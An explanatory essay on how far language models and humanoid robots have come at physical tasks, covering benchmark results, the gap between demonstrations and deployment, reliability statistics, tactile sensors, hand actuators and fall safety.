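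His description holds up better when a model has to report on the physical world. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to simulated and real robots. In one simulated task, the model moved four eggs into a holder and reported that they had stayed there, but the simulator scored the attempt as a failure. In another, it judged that a mug was hanging from a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. The paper lists checking whether a physical task has succeeded among the model's main weaknesses.

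Brooks has also denied that language models matter much to robotics. In an article excerpted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, Samuel Greengard quotes him as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." For several years this seemed about right. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a job, such as cleaning up a spill, into steps, but other software had to work out the movements, which proved harder.

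GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can choose the movements too. It specifies where the robot's gripper should go, looks at the result and tries again. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks AI systems by how well they control robots across several benchmarks. In November, general-purpose language models held the top two places, ahead of every model built for robots. Brooks could answer that language had little to do with this result. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) links the improvement to a jump in spatial reasoning, which also showed in Astra's 3D models of houses and car parts. If that explanation is correct, Brooks would still be wrong about what language models can do, even though language itself contributed little.

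Other roboticists disagree about how far this will go. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" that one large model could both reason well and control a robot's movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, did not expect this to happen, because Astra is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. Haoxiang You of Yale called Astra "not very useful" at present, but said its abilities had shocked people. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, predicts that engineers will overcome the delays and unreliability. Benjie Holson, who wrote the list of manipulation challenges, told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he used to be fairly dubious about language models in robotics and had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple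 grippers.

### Language models at the controls

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a test of how well language models can control a whole humanoid in ten simulated household and light industrial tasks. The robot was a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout, so the firm scored 100 attempts per model.

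The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed to play a given melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time. If those walks all counted as successes, these four tasks accounted for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six, which included chess, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. The models did worst at household chores. Across all the models, 90 attempts to load a dish into a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack, and no attempt at the laundry ended with an item in the washing machine.

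These results count against the meaning thesis. To add on an abacus, a model has to connect the word "abacus" with an object in a camera image, and the number with moving particular beads. It did not learn those words by handling things. Five practice runs might teach it a robot's quirks, but they probably would not teach it what the words in its instructions mean. The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had trained Astra on many recordings of robots, and it doesn't apply to models that learn from text alone.

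Understanding a situation in words also carries over imperfectly to controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday scenarios, both as text and as scenes in which they controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to expose failures, so failure rates in real use would differ. Still, a defender of the meaning thesis could say that the model knew the word "toddler" but couldn't recognize a toddler. A simpler explanation is that the model sees poorly, which better image training might fix without giving it a body.

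The skill thesis fits the failures best, but it also needs narrowing. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, reports that Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 simulated attempts at tasks that mostly involved picking up and placing objects. The best specialized robot model succeeded in 18 of 50 without training on those tasks. So a general model can acquire some physical skill without long practice in a body. With multi-fingered hands, however, Astra scored 16.6 out of 100, compared with 44.2 for a robot model trained on 1,000 demonstrations.

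Astra's troubles on real robots followed the same pattern. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports tests on eight machines, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra was given instructions written by a person but no demonstrations. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. On one pair of robot hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp, then succeeded in all three further attempts after someone supplied ready-made finger movements.

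Some of the gaps are closing quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Such a large improvement from a new version of a general-purpose model suggests that learning to handle soft objects does not require having a body.

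### What a simulation leaves out

Most simulators pause while the model works out its next move. This matters a lot for systems as slow as Astra, because a real robot cannot stop mid-step to wait for the model. In the Galbot team's tests, the model needed 250 requests of about 40 seconds each, or more than two and three-quarter hours of computing, to produce 30 seconds of walking. Even then, none of its five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal. When the other team had Astra move an object with a real G1, a single trial took over an hour, and the model spent about 90 percent of each run computing.

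Mistakes also do less harm when time is stopped. In one set of simulated tasks, Astra's success rate roughly tripled when the researchers allowed it ten times as many steps, because it could detect and correct errors. Real hardware often does not allow so many attempts. When a gripper pressed on the table while folding cloth, the robot's safety system usually ended the trial. During repeated grasps, the motors in one hand stalled under load until a finger joint reached 62 °C and the attempt had to stop. Both trials of a robot collecting flowers ended because its torso overheated.

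A simulation can include the passage of time. The same researchers built a virtual apartment where time keeps passing, and put Astra in charge of a robot in it. Watching an egg through the robot's camera, the model correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But the burner went off about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. In another episode, the robot took milk to the refrigerator, moved on to the fruit and left the refrigerator door open for almost eight minutes. These were a few selected episodes, so they show how the model fails but can't establish how often. The egg clearly illustrates what Brooks meant by "situated", because Astra's decision fitted the world it had seen, but that world had changed by the time the robot acted.

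Faster chips and smaller models will reduce the delay, but engineers already avoid some of it by letting a fast controller handle balance and small movements while the language model makes occasional decisions. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. The Galbot team combined Astra with the robot model that had scored 44.2 points with multi-fingered hands. Astra changed only about 12 percent of the movements, and the score rose to 61.6. This arrangement resembles Brooks's layers of 1986, with a slower layer occasionally overriding the quick reactions below it. The main difference is that the top layer is full of the concepts that Kirsh said a robot would need.

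## The difference between a demonstration and a deployment

Most of the robot results described so far come from demonstrations, under conditions that companies or researchers chose, rather than from regular use by customers. A pilot is the step between a demonstration and a deployment, in which a robot works at a customer's site on a small scale. Rivière and Denain's review for Epoch AI, *Where autonomy works*, uses five stages, the first three covering research and lab work. It puts assembling Ikea furniture in the first stage, connecting the cables inside a PC in the second, sorting packages on a conveyor belt in the third, and picking varied items in a warehouse in the fifth, "production deployment."

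### What a video can leave out

A video can make a robot look much closer to deployment than it is. A person may be controlling it out of view. In 2025 Brooks added a category to his yearly scorecard, "hemming and hawing," mostly for technologies that seem to work on their own but rely on human help that the companies never disclose.

The company also chooses which attempt to publish, so even a robot that succeeds one time in twenty can produce a flawless video in about 20 attempts. Editing can also hide how slow a robot is. When Skild AI showed a robot putting earphones into their charging case, the speed of the video varied, so Epoch AI could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

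It is harder to tell whether a robot has practiced with the specific objects in a demonstration. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door and a lockbox, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Epoch AI that the company had trained it on those particular locks. People may also do part of the job. A robot at Berkeley positioned the planks of a simple Ikea shelf while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to hold.

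Finally, someone may reset the scene after each attempt by putting the objects back where they started. Epoch AI suspects that many industrial demonstrations depend heavily on this. A robot in a home would have to fetch the next towel itself and deal with any mess from its last failure.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose a robot picks up a part correctly 96 percent of the time, and one pick does not affect the next. The chance that ten picks in a row succeed is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 percent. If the robot makes 300 picks an hour, it will fail about 12 times an hour, and someone will have to sort out a problem every five minutes on average.

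It takes many trials to show that a robot is much better than this. If it fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a poor robot sometimes has a lucky run, so a tester looks for the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 percent of the time, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Ten perfect trials rule out only failure rates above 26 percent, and a single success rules out only those above 95 percent.

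The same rule works for time. An hour without a stoppage shows only that the robot stops less than three times an hour on average. To show that it averages at least eight hours, a full shift, between stoppages, a company would have to run it for 24 hours without one. All of this assumes that the conditions match the customer's and that the company reports every trial, since its best hour alone would show much less.

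### The long tail and the value of a second try

Each further gain in reliability tends to take more work than the last because of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause most failures. In the invented example below, a robot fails whenever it meets one of 1,120 awkward situations, such as two parts stuck together or a label covering the spot where it would grip. It succeeds in every other situation, and its overall success rate is 96 percent.

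| How often each situation occurs | Number of such situations | Share of picks that fail because of them |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 picks | 20 | 2% |
| Once in 10,000 picks | 100 | 1% |
| Once in 100,000 picks | 1,000 | 1% |

Engineers can halve the robot's failures by fixing the 20 most common situations that cause them. They must fix another 100 to reach a 99 percent success rate and another 900 to reach 99.9 percent. Those last 900 are also slow to find. Working nonstop at 300 picks an hour, the robot would encounter each one only about once every two weeks.

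The example assumes that every situation needs its own fix. Companies that train a single model on many tasks are betting otherwise, because a model that has learned to grip oily metal might also be able to grip wet metal. But Benjie Holson told Scientific American that a robot that works in a demonstration might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step toward handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

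In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) says he thinks a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a lab demonstration before it works 99.9 percent of the time at low cost, and ten more years for each additional nine of reliability. By this rule, household tasks that robots first demonstrated in late 2025 would not reach 99.9 percent reliability before late 2035. Brooks gives no data to support the rule, and it might not hold for a model that learned many tasks at once.

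A robot that detects its mistakes can do much better than its success rate per attempt suggests. If the robot with a 96 percent success rate detects nine out of ten failures and tries once more, with the same chance of success, it still fails in the 0.4 percent of picks where it misses its mistake and in another 0.14 percent where the second attempt also fails. Its success rate rises to about 99.5 percent, and the 12 failures in 300 picks fall to fewer than two. Most of the remaining failures are ones the robot did not detect, so perfect checking would help more than halving the number of bad grips would. GPT-6 Astra's difficulty in judging whether it has finished a task is therefore a serious weakness.

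The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but many real failures repeat. A second try helps less if the cause persists, as when a part is too slippery for the gripper, and it is no use if the first try broke the object.

### The evidence from factories, warehouses and homes

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on November 10, 2026. Google had tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. The robot took loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands, while a second model kept track of the job. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded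 96 percent of the time and that the project is still a proof of concept.

This was real work on an active production line, which is better evidence than a lab video. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from 80 to 99.9 percent, whereas 2,400 successes in 2,500 trials would narrow that range to about 95 to 97 percent.

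The meaning of a 96 percent success rate also depends on what counts as a success. If a success is one bracket handled correctly, the robot would fill a set of ten without error only about 66 percent of the time. If a success is a whole set of ten, the robot must handle each bracket correctly 99.6 percent of the time, which is far more impressive.

Google's lab results varied widely by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75 percent, and swept trash into a dustpan in 52 percent. The baseline model's success rates on the same tasks were 0, 29 and 0 percent.

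The last zero is puzzling because Google DeepMind had earlier reported 32 percent on a dustpan task for Gemini Robotics 2, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The two tests probably used different hands, arrangements or models. Small changes in a task can matter just as much. The model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in.

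The table compares the Mercedes trial with other leading results from 2025 and 2026, mostly as Epoch AI reports them.

| Robot and task | Setting | Success rate | Speed and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 sorts brackets for Mercedes-Benz | Pilot on two production lines, number of trials undisclosed | 96% | Autonomous, speed undisclosed |
| Figure's humanoid sorts packages | One-hour uncut demonstration | About 95% | About four times slower than a person; recovered when it struggled |
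| CATL's humanoids plug connectors into battery packs | Deployed by the company itself | 99%, by the company's account | As fast as a person, by the company's account |
| Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows varied items | Working warehouse | Over 99%, by roboticists' estimate for such systems | Close to a person's speed; calls for help in rare cases |
| Physical Intelligence's robots do everyday tasks | Demonstrations | 52% on average | Mostly four to ten times slower than a person; autonomous |

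Amazon's Vulcan, the robot with the strongest record of commercial use, is a fixed arm rather than a humanoid. It has a very limited range of movement and works in an area that people stay out of. Amazon was able to arrange the warehouse to suit it, so the robot avoids many of the rare situations it would otherwise face. Epoch AI's interviews with roboticists suggest that such systems may even reach 99.9 percent reliability.

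CATL, a battery maker, has the most surprising result among the humanoids, because its connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. If its figures are right, humanoids can already do at least one delicate factory job at a useful speed. A 99 percent success rate still means three failures in every 300 connectors, so a person or another system has to catch them. Figure's hour-long video is useful because most companies publish short, edited clips. But one hour with a few kinds of package is little evidence of how the robot would handle a week of ordinary parcels.

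Homes are harder because people don't rebuild their kitchens to suit robots. Epoch AI judged that laundry folding and tidying were closest to deployment, because Physical Intelligence's models had done both tasks in homes and with objects that were new to them. At the time of the review, no robot had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad. Robots may still need human help after customers take them home. 1X, for example, plans to have employees assist its home robot by remote control. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, considers sending people to the Moon "more straightforward" than developing a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher, a standard that a single successful attempt would not meet.

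### Holson's contest

Companies usually choose the tasks they demonstrate. The 15 household tasks in Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* are a fairer test because he chose them in advance and doubted that robots would soon manage them. He asked for an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working on its own, and allowed it ten times as long as he had taken himself. Under these rules he disqualified one of his own robots, which had once got through a self-closing pull door but needed over four minutes and a special doorstop.

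He arranged the tasks into five events with bronze, silver and gold medals. He expected robots to complete some of the bronze tasks within two months and the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He thought hanging a dress shirt was three to ten years away, because buttons are difficult and a strong, skillful hand is hard to fit inside a sleeve.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
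| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door with a lever: unclaimed in January 2026 | Self-closing pull door with a lever: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed in January 2026 |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
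| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange without tools: reportedly Xingdong Era, April 2026 |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

By January 2026, robots had done 12 of the 15 tasks. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence described where it had departed from the rules. It used robots fixed in one place for some tasks. Its robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson wanted someone to drop a bunch of keys into the robot's hand. The robot also peeled an orange with a metal tool, which the company did not count as a success. It could not do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

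A Chinese company, Xingdong Era, may since have built a robot that can peel an orange by hand. According to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), it did so 35 percent faster than the American company Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool. It also beat that robot's times on the key and sock tasks.

Holson's forecast was too cautious. But his rules did not limit the number of attempts or stop a company from preparing the room, so the contest tested whether robots could do the tasks once. Physical Intelligence reported its average success rate anyway, and said its robots got 72 percent of the way through a task on average. Many failures therefore came after the robot had done much of the work. That is encouraging for engineers, but a partly finished task may not satisfy a customer.

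After these results, Holson told Scientific American that he now thinks home robots are at least six years away. He had previously thought at least 15, and he revised his estimate because he had not expected even a useful demonstration in a human space so soon. He still names reliability and safety as the main obstacles. His new estimate deserves some weight because he was an early skeptic who changed his view quickly, but six years is a lower limit.

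His second list closes some loopholes in the first. After readers complained that robots might wave a sponge without cleaning anything, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* added a large ketchup spill that the robot must remove without leaving any residue. Other tasks include throwing a yo-yo, putting a cover on a duvet and sliding a fried egg onto a plate without breaking it, which Holson himself manages only two times out of three. He also dropped his ban on sped-up video, joking that getting robot companies to post anything else was "level impossible."

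One of the new tasks is to hammer a nail flush with the wood. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (August 2026) reported that humanoids at a separate competition had broken sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

### Where failures are cheap

Robots do not have to be nearly perfect to be worth using. Suppose each successful pick saves a company 10 cents. Leaving aside the price of the robot, it comes out ahead if

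failure rate < 0.10 / (0.10 + cost of a failure in dollars)

If a failure costs $1 because a worker has to walk over and pick up a box, the robot can fail up to 9 percent of the time before it loses money, so one that succeeds 96 percent of the time is good enough. If a failure costs $50 because the wrong bracket stops a car halfway down the line, the limit is 0.2 percent, and the same robot would lose money.

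Epoch AI estimates that a general-purpose robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90 percent reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. This suggests that robots can be useful below 99.9 percent reliability. A badly folded shirt does little harm, and a slow robot can work while its owner is out, though the owner then can't free it if it gets stuck under a chair. Mistakes matter more in cooking, because a burned meal is ruined and an error at the stove can be dangerous.

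Slowness matters more in factories. Epoch AI argues that a robot can make up for it by working 20 hours a day, but that matches a person's eight-hour shift only if the robot is no more than 2.5 times slower. According to the same review, robots are typically three to ten times slower. Figure's package sorter, which is four times slower, would do five hours of human work in a 20-hour day.

Robots that do a few jobs, chosen so that failures are minor, therefore have an advantage. A general-purpose robot could start with those jobs too, and its maker could add others as it became more reliable. It would be useful long before it could do most of what people do, but until then it would fall well short of what Musk and others have promised.

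Companies can also reduce the labor cost of failures by having each worker help several robots. If a robot fails 12 times an hour and each failure takes 30 seconds to fix, it needs six minutes of help an hour, so in principle one worker could look after ten. But calls for help can arrive together. When a power outage knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests for confirmation that the company's staff fell behind, and Brooks describes waiting cars blocking intersections.

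## Hands, motors and touch

Some roboticists argue that better AI alone cannot give robots human dexterity, because robot hands sense too little and their motors are too weak, too stiff or too fragile. This could mean that no control policy could do certain tasks with today's hands, or that a policy could do them only slowly or only until the hand broke. Either limit would be enough to delay products, but only the first would mean that better AI couldn't help.

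### Brooks's argument from touch

Brooks made the best-known case for the importance of touch in September 2025. Figure and Tesla had just announced that they would train their humanoids on video of people using their hands. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up. His argument has three premises:

1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
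2. A machine can learn a skill only from data that contain the information the skill depends on.
3. Video leaves out what a hand feels, and nobody has a good way to record touch, store it and play it back.

He concluded that these robots would not become dexterous, no matter how much the companies spent on training. He defended the premise about data by pointing to the carefully engineered inputs behind earlier machine learning successes.

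His evidence that touch is important to people comes partly from Roland Johansson, who has studied it for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. In one of Johansson's videos, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. She tries again after an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, and fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. When she has a match, she fumbles to turn it the right way round. Lighting it takes her about four times as long as before.

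The video shows one person who had no time to adapt, and she did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. But *Open-Source Instrumented Object to Study Dexterous Object Manipulation* (Córdova Bulens, du Bois de Dunilac and colleagues, 2024) also describes dexterity as "severely impaired" when the fingers are numb. A reader told Brooks about a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. He replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's. He argued that nobody without touch could reach into an inside pocket of a bag and pull out the right object without looking, as he does.

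The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure and vibration, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Of the four types, some adapt slowly and keep firing while pressure lasts, and others adapt fast and fire when it changes.

| Receptor | Adapts | Area it covers | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | Slowly | Small | Gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture |
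| Meissner | Fast | Small | Tiny vibrations when an object starts to slip |
| Pacinian | Fast | Large | Vibrations from farther away, such as the far end of a tool |
| Ruffini | Slowly | Large | Stretching of the skin |

In *Fast and accurate edge orientation processing during object manipulation*, Pruszynski, Flanagan and Johansson (2018) found that people used the direction of an edge within 200 milliseconds of touching it.

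All this is about human hands, though, and a robot might get the same information another way. When a reader made this objection, Brooks answered that he was ruling out only ordinary color cameras. But even those can provide some information about force. Benjie Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the object squashing, and the policy can judge from this how hard the robot is pressing. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, it can see the knife push down into the bread.

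### What tactile sensors measure

Robots can also have their own sense of touch. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared six tactile sensors that fit on a robot's fingers. Response time in this comparison is how long a sensor took to reach 90 percent of its highest reading.

| Sensor | How it works | What it measures | Response time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force-sensing resistor | Pressure changes its electrical resistance | One overall pressure | 0.02 s | $5 |
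| FlexiTac | A grid of such resistors | Pressure at 384 points | 0.17 s | $35 |
| eGain | Pressure narrows channels of liquid metal | Pressure at 6 points | 1.13 s | $5 |
| eFlesh | Magnets shift inside a soft printed block | Pressure and sideways force at 5 points | 0.03 s | $35 |
| Daimon | A camera watches a soft membrane from behind | Pressure and sideways force on a 320 × 240 grid | 0.13 s | $965 |
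| Contact microphone | A disc under the fingertip picks up vibrations | Vibration only | 0.04 s | $27 |

Robot touch sensors can capture fine detail. The Daimon's grid has 76,800 points, far more than the number of receptors in a human fingertip. But detail didn't matter much on the three tasks the team tried: lifting a can of unknown weight, inserting a plug and turning a container on a table. The cheap sensors did about as well as the expensive one, although harder tasks might show a difference. Each sensor does only part of what skin does. The microphone can detect a slip but not a steady grip, and the cheapest resistor can't locate the contact on the finger.

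Durability looks like a bigger problem. Zorin and colleagues pressed most of the sensors 60 times over an hour, and the readings of FlexiTac and eFlesh drifted even in that time. A robot that makes 300 picks an hour would close its fingers 60 times in 12 minutes, so the test is little evidence of whether a sensor would survive months in a warehouse. New pads can also give different readings from the ones they replace, which could cause a policy trained on the old ones to make mistakes. Holson calls touch sensors expensive and delicate. The prices in the table suggest that the simple ones are no longer expensive, but they may still be delicate.

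### How much touch helps

The clearest test so far comes from Toyota Research Institute. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, ran 1,000 trials with a two-fingered gripper, some with FlexiTac pads and some without. For three tasks, they also varied whether the policy had a wrist camera in addition to its other cameras. The table shows how often the policy succeeded in 60 trials.

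| Task | No wrist camera or touch | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

The robot placed a rigid block in a box in 60 percent of trials, with or without touch. Touch helped most when the robot couldn't see the contact or had to maintain steady pressure. The bag task resembles Brooks's example of reaching into a pocket, though it didn't test whether the robot could tell several objects apart by feel. Adding a wrist camera to touch did not clearly help, and the drop from 82 to 72 percent may be due to chance.

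Touch also helps hands with many joints. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two five-fingered hands, each with 22 degrees of freedom, for tasks such as opening a lock and screwing in a light bulb. On six of the 12 tasks, with some credit for partial success, their model averaged 65 percent with touch and 42 percent without. But simply feeding touch readings into an existing model lowered its average across all 12 tasks from 17 to 6 percent.

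The same experiment counts partly against Brooks, because the model had first trained on 22,889 hours of first-person video of people's hands. Without that video, its average on the six tasks fell from 65 to 34 percent, a bigger drop than removing touch caused. Brooks is probably right that video isn't enough, but it seems to teach a robot a lot about using its hands.

Touch was useful in most other tests with multi-fingered hands. In *Dex-X* (2026), a robot picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts with vision and touch, 14 without vision and 11 without touch. *TransDex* (2026) tested transparent objects, which are hard for cameras to see, and a policy without touch often dropped a flask when shaking it. *Evo-DexBench* (2026) found that touch helped on most of 30 tasks. These tests may overstate the benefit, because researchers who design a model around touch have less reason to optimize the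 version without it.

A robot may need touch more while it is learning than while it is working. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, trained a policy that used cameras and touch, then trained a camera-only policy to imitate both its movements and the internal signals that produced them. On four real tasks, the camera-only policy succeeded in 72.5 percent of attempts, compared with 76.25 percent for the original and 50 percent for a policy trained without the original to imitate. If this works more widely, a company could put delicate tactile sensors only on the robots that collect its training data and leave them off the robots it sells. That would still fit Brooks's claim that the data must include touch.

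### Why strong fingers are clumsy

A robot hand that senses contact must also react to it gently, but its actuators make this difficult. Small electric motors spin fast and produce little torque, or turning force, while a finger has to move slowly and press hard, so engineers put gears between the motor and the finger joint. With a gear ratio of N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets about N times the motor's torque.

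Gears also make the motor feel heavier. When an object pushes back on the finger, the joint has to drag the motor around with it. To speed up the joint by a given amount, the motor has to speed up N times as much, which takes N times the torque. Seen from the joint, the gears multiply that torque by N again:

inertia felt at the joint = N² × inertia of the motor

Suppose a motor with an inertia of 10⁻⁷ kg·m² and a torque of 0.005 newton-meters drives a finger that is 8 centimeters long and weighs 50 grams. The numbers are invented but realistic for a small motor.

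| Gear ratio | Force at the fingertip | Mass the motor adds at the fingertip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 newtons, enough to hold up 64 grams | 1.6 grams |
| 100 | 6 newtons, enough to hold up 640 grams | 156 grams |

The higher gear ratio makes the finger ten times stronger, but the motor then adds a hundred times as much effective mass. When the fingertip bumps into an egg, it hits as if the finger weighed four times as much. Software can make the finger give way, but only after a sensor has detected the bump.

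Friction in the gears hides light contact too. Engineers can use the current in a finger's motor to estimate how hard the finger is pressing, without a tactile sensor. But if friction takes up 0.05 newton-meters of torque at the joint, they cannot detect a fingertip push of less than about 0.6 newtons, roughly the weight of an egg.

Fewer gears and a bigger motor would solve both problems, but a bigger motor may not fit in the hand. Some designers put the motors in the forearm and connect them to the fingers with cables, as tendons connect a person's forearm muscles to the fingers. This keeps the hand light, but the cables stretch, rub and eventually break. Motors inside the hand need no cables, but they must be tiny, so they need more gearing and shed heat poorly. Doubling a motor's torque takes twice the current and produces four times the heat, even when the hand is only holding something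 still.

*The Myth Buster*, published by Brooks's current company, Robust AI, quotes him as saying that robots that lift things might become twice as efficient, but not three or four times. He infers that their prices will not fall exponentially the way computer chip prices did. That seems right, but mass production could still make motors and gears much cheaper without making them more efficient. Efficiency matters more for battery life than for price, and Brooks put the battery life of the humanoids of January 2026 at minutes rather than hours.

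### Why grippers and suction cups still dominate

Most working robots avoid these difficulties by using very simple hands. The gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells over 1,000 kinds. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use.

The more joints a hand has, the harder it is to make durable. Suppose each actuator has a 99 percent chance of lasting a year without repair. A gripper with one actuator has that same chance, but a hand with 22 has only about an 80 percent chance (0.99²²), if the actuators fail independently and the hand needs them all.

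Suction cups need even less control. The robot chooses where to place the cup, which bends to fit the surface, and the vacuum holds the object. Shipping companies have also adapted their packages, using soft bags made of plastics that the cups don't tear. In January 2026 Brooks reported that suction grippers had improved but jointed hands had not. He expects many future hands to be specialized, for example for fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expects dexterous hands to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

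Simple grippers rule out some tasks. Physical Intelligence's grippers could not fit into the shirt sleeve, and more training would not have changed that. Holson's second list includes other tasks of this kind, such as sorting five playing cards while hiding them from an opponent. Jointed hands can attempt such tasks but are not yet good at them. The jointed hands in *T-Rex* scored 57 percent at dealing cards and 35 percent at screwing in a light bulb.

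### When a heavy robot falls

Legs also affect where a humanoid can work. Human legs are springy, with tendons that store energy from one step to the next. Most humanoids have stiff legs and keep their balance with powerful motors. When one trips, it has to throw a leg forward very fast to catch itself, and the leg can hit anyone in the way. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot.

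He also warns against judging full-size robots by small ones. If a robot becomes twice as tall and keeps its proportions, its mass increases eightfold, and Brooks calculates that it needs eight times as much energy to move in the same way. In a fall the difference is even greater, because the heavier body also drops twice as far:

energy of a fall = mass × gravity × height of the drop

Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by 8 and the distance it falls by 2, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy. If the center of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops 0.8 meters, the fall releases about 470 joules. A half-size copy would weigh 7.5 kilograms and release about 29 joules.

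Better policies can make falls rarer, but they can't help when the power fails. Factory robots normally have an emergency button that cuts power to the motors, and pressing it on a balancing robot may make it fall on someone. Brooks braked the arms of his earlier robots with the current that their unpowered motors generated, but he says nobody has invented an equivalent for legs. Makers can build lighter humanoids, but these can't carry much or support an elderly person.

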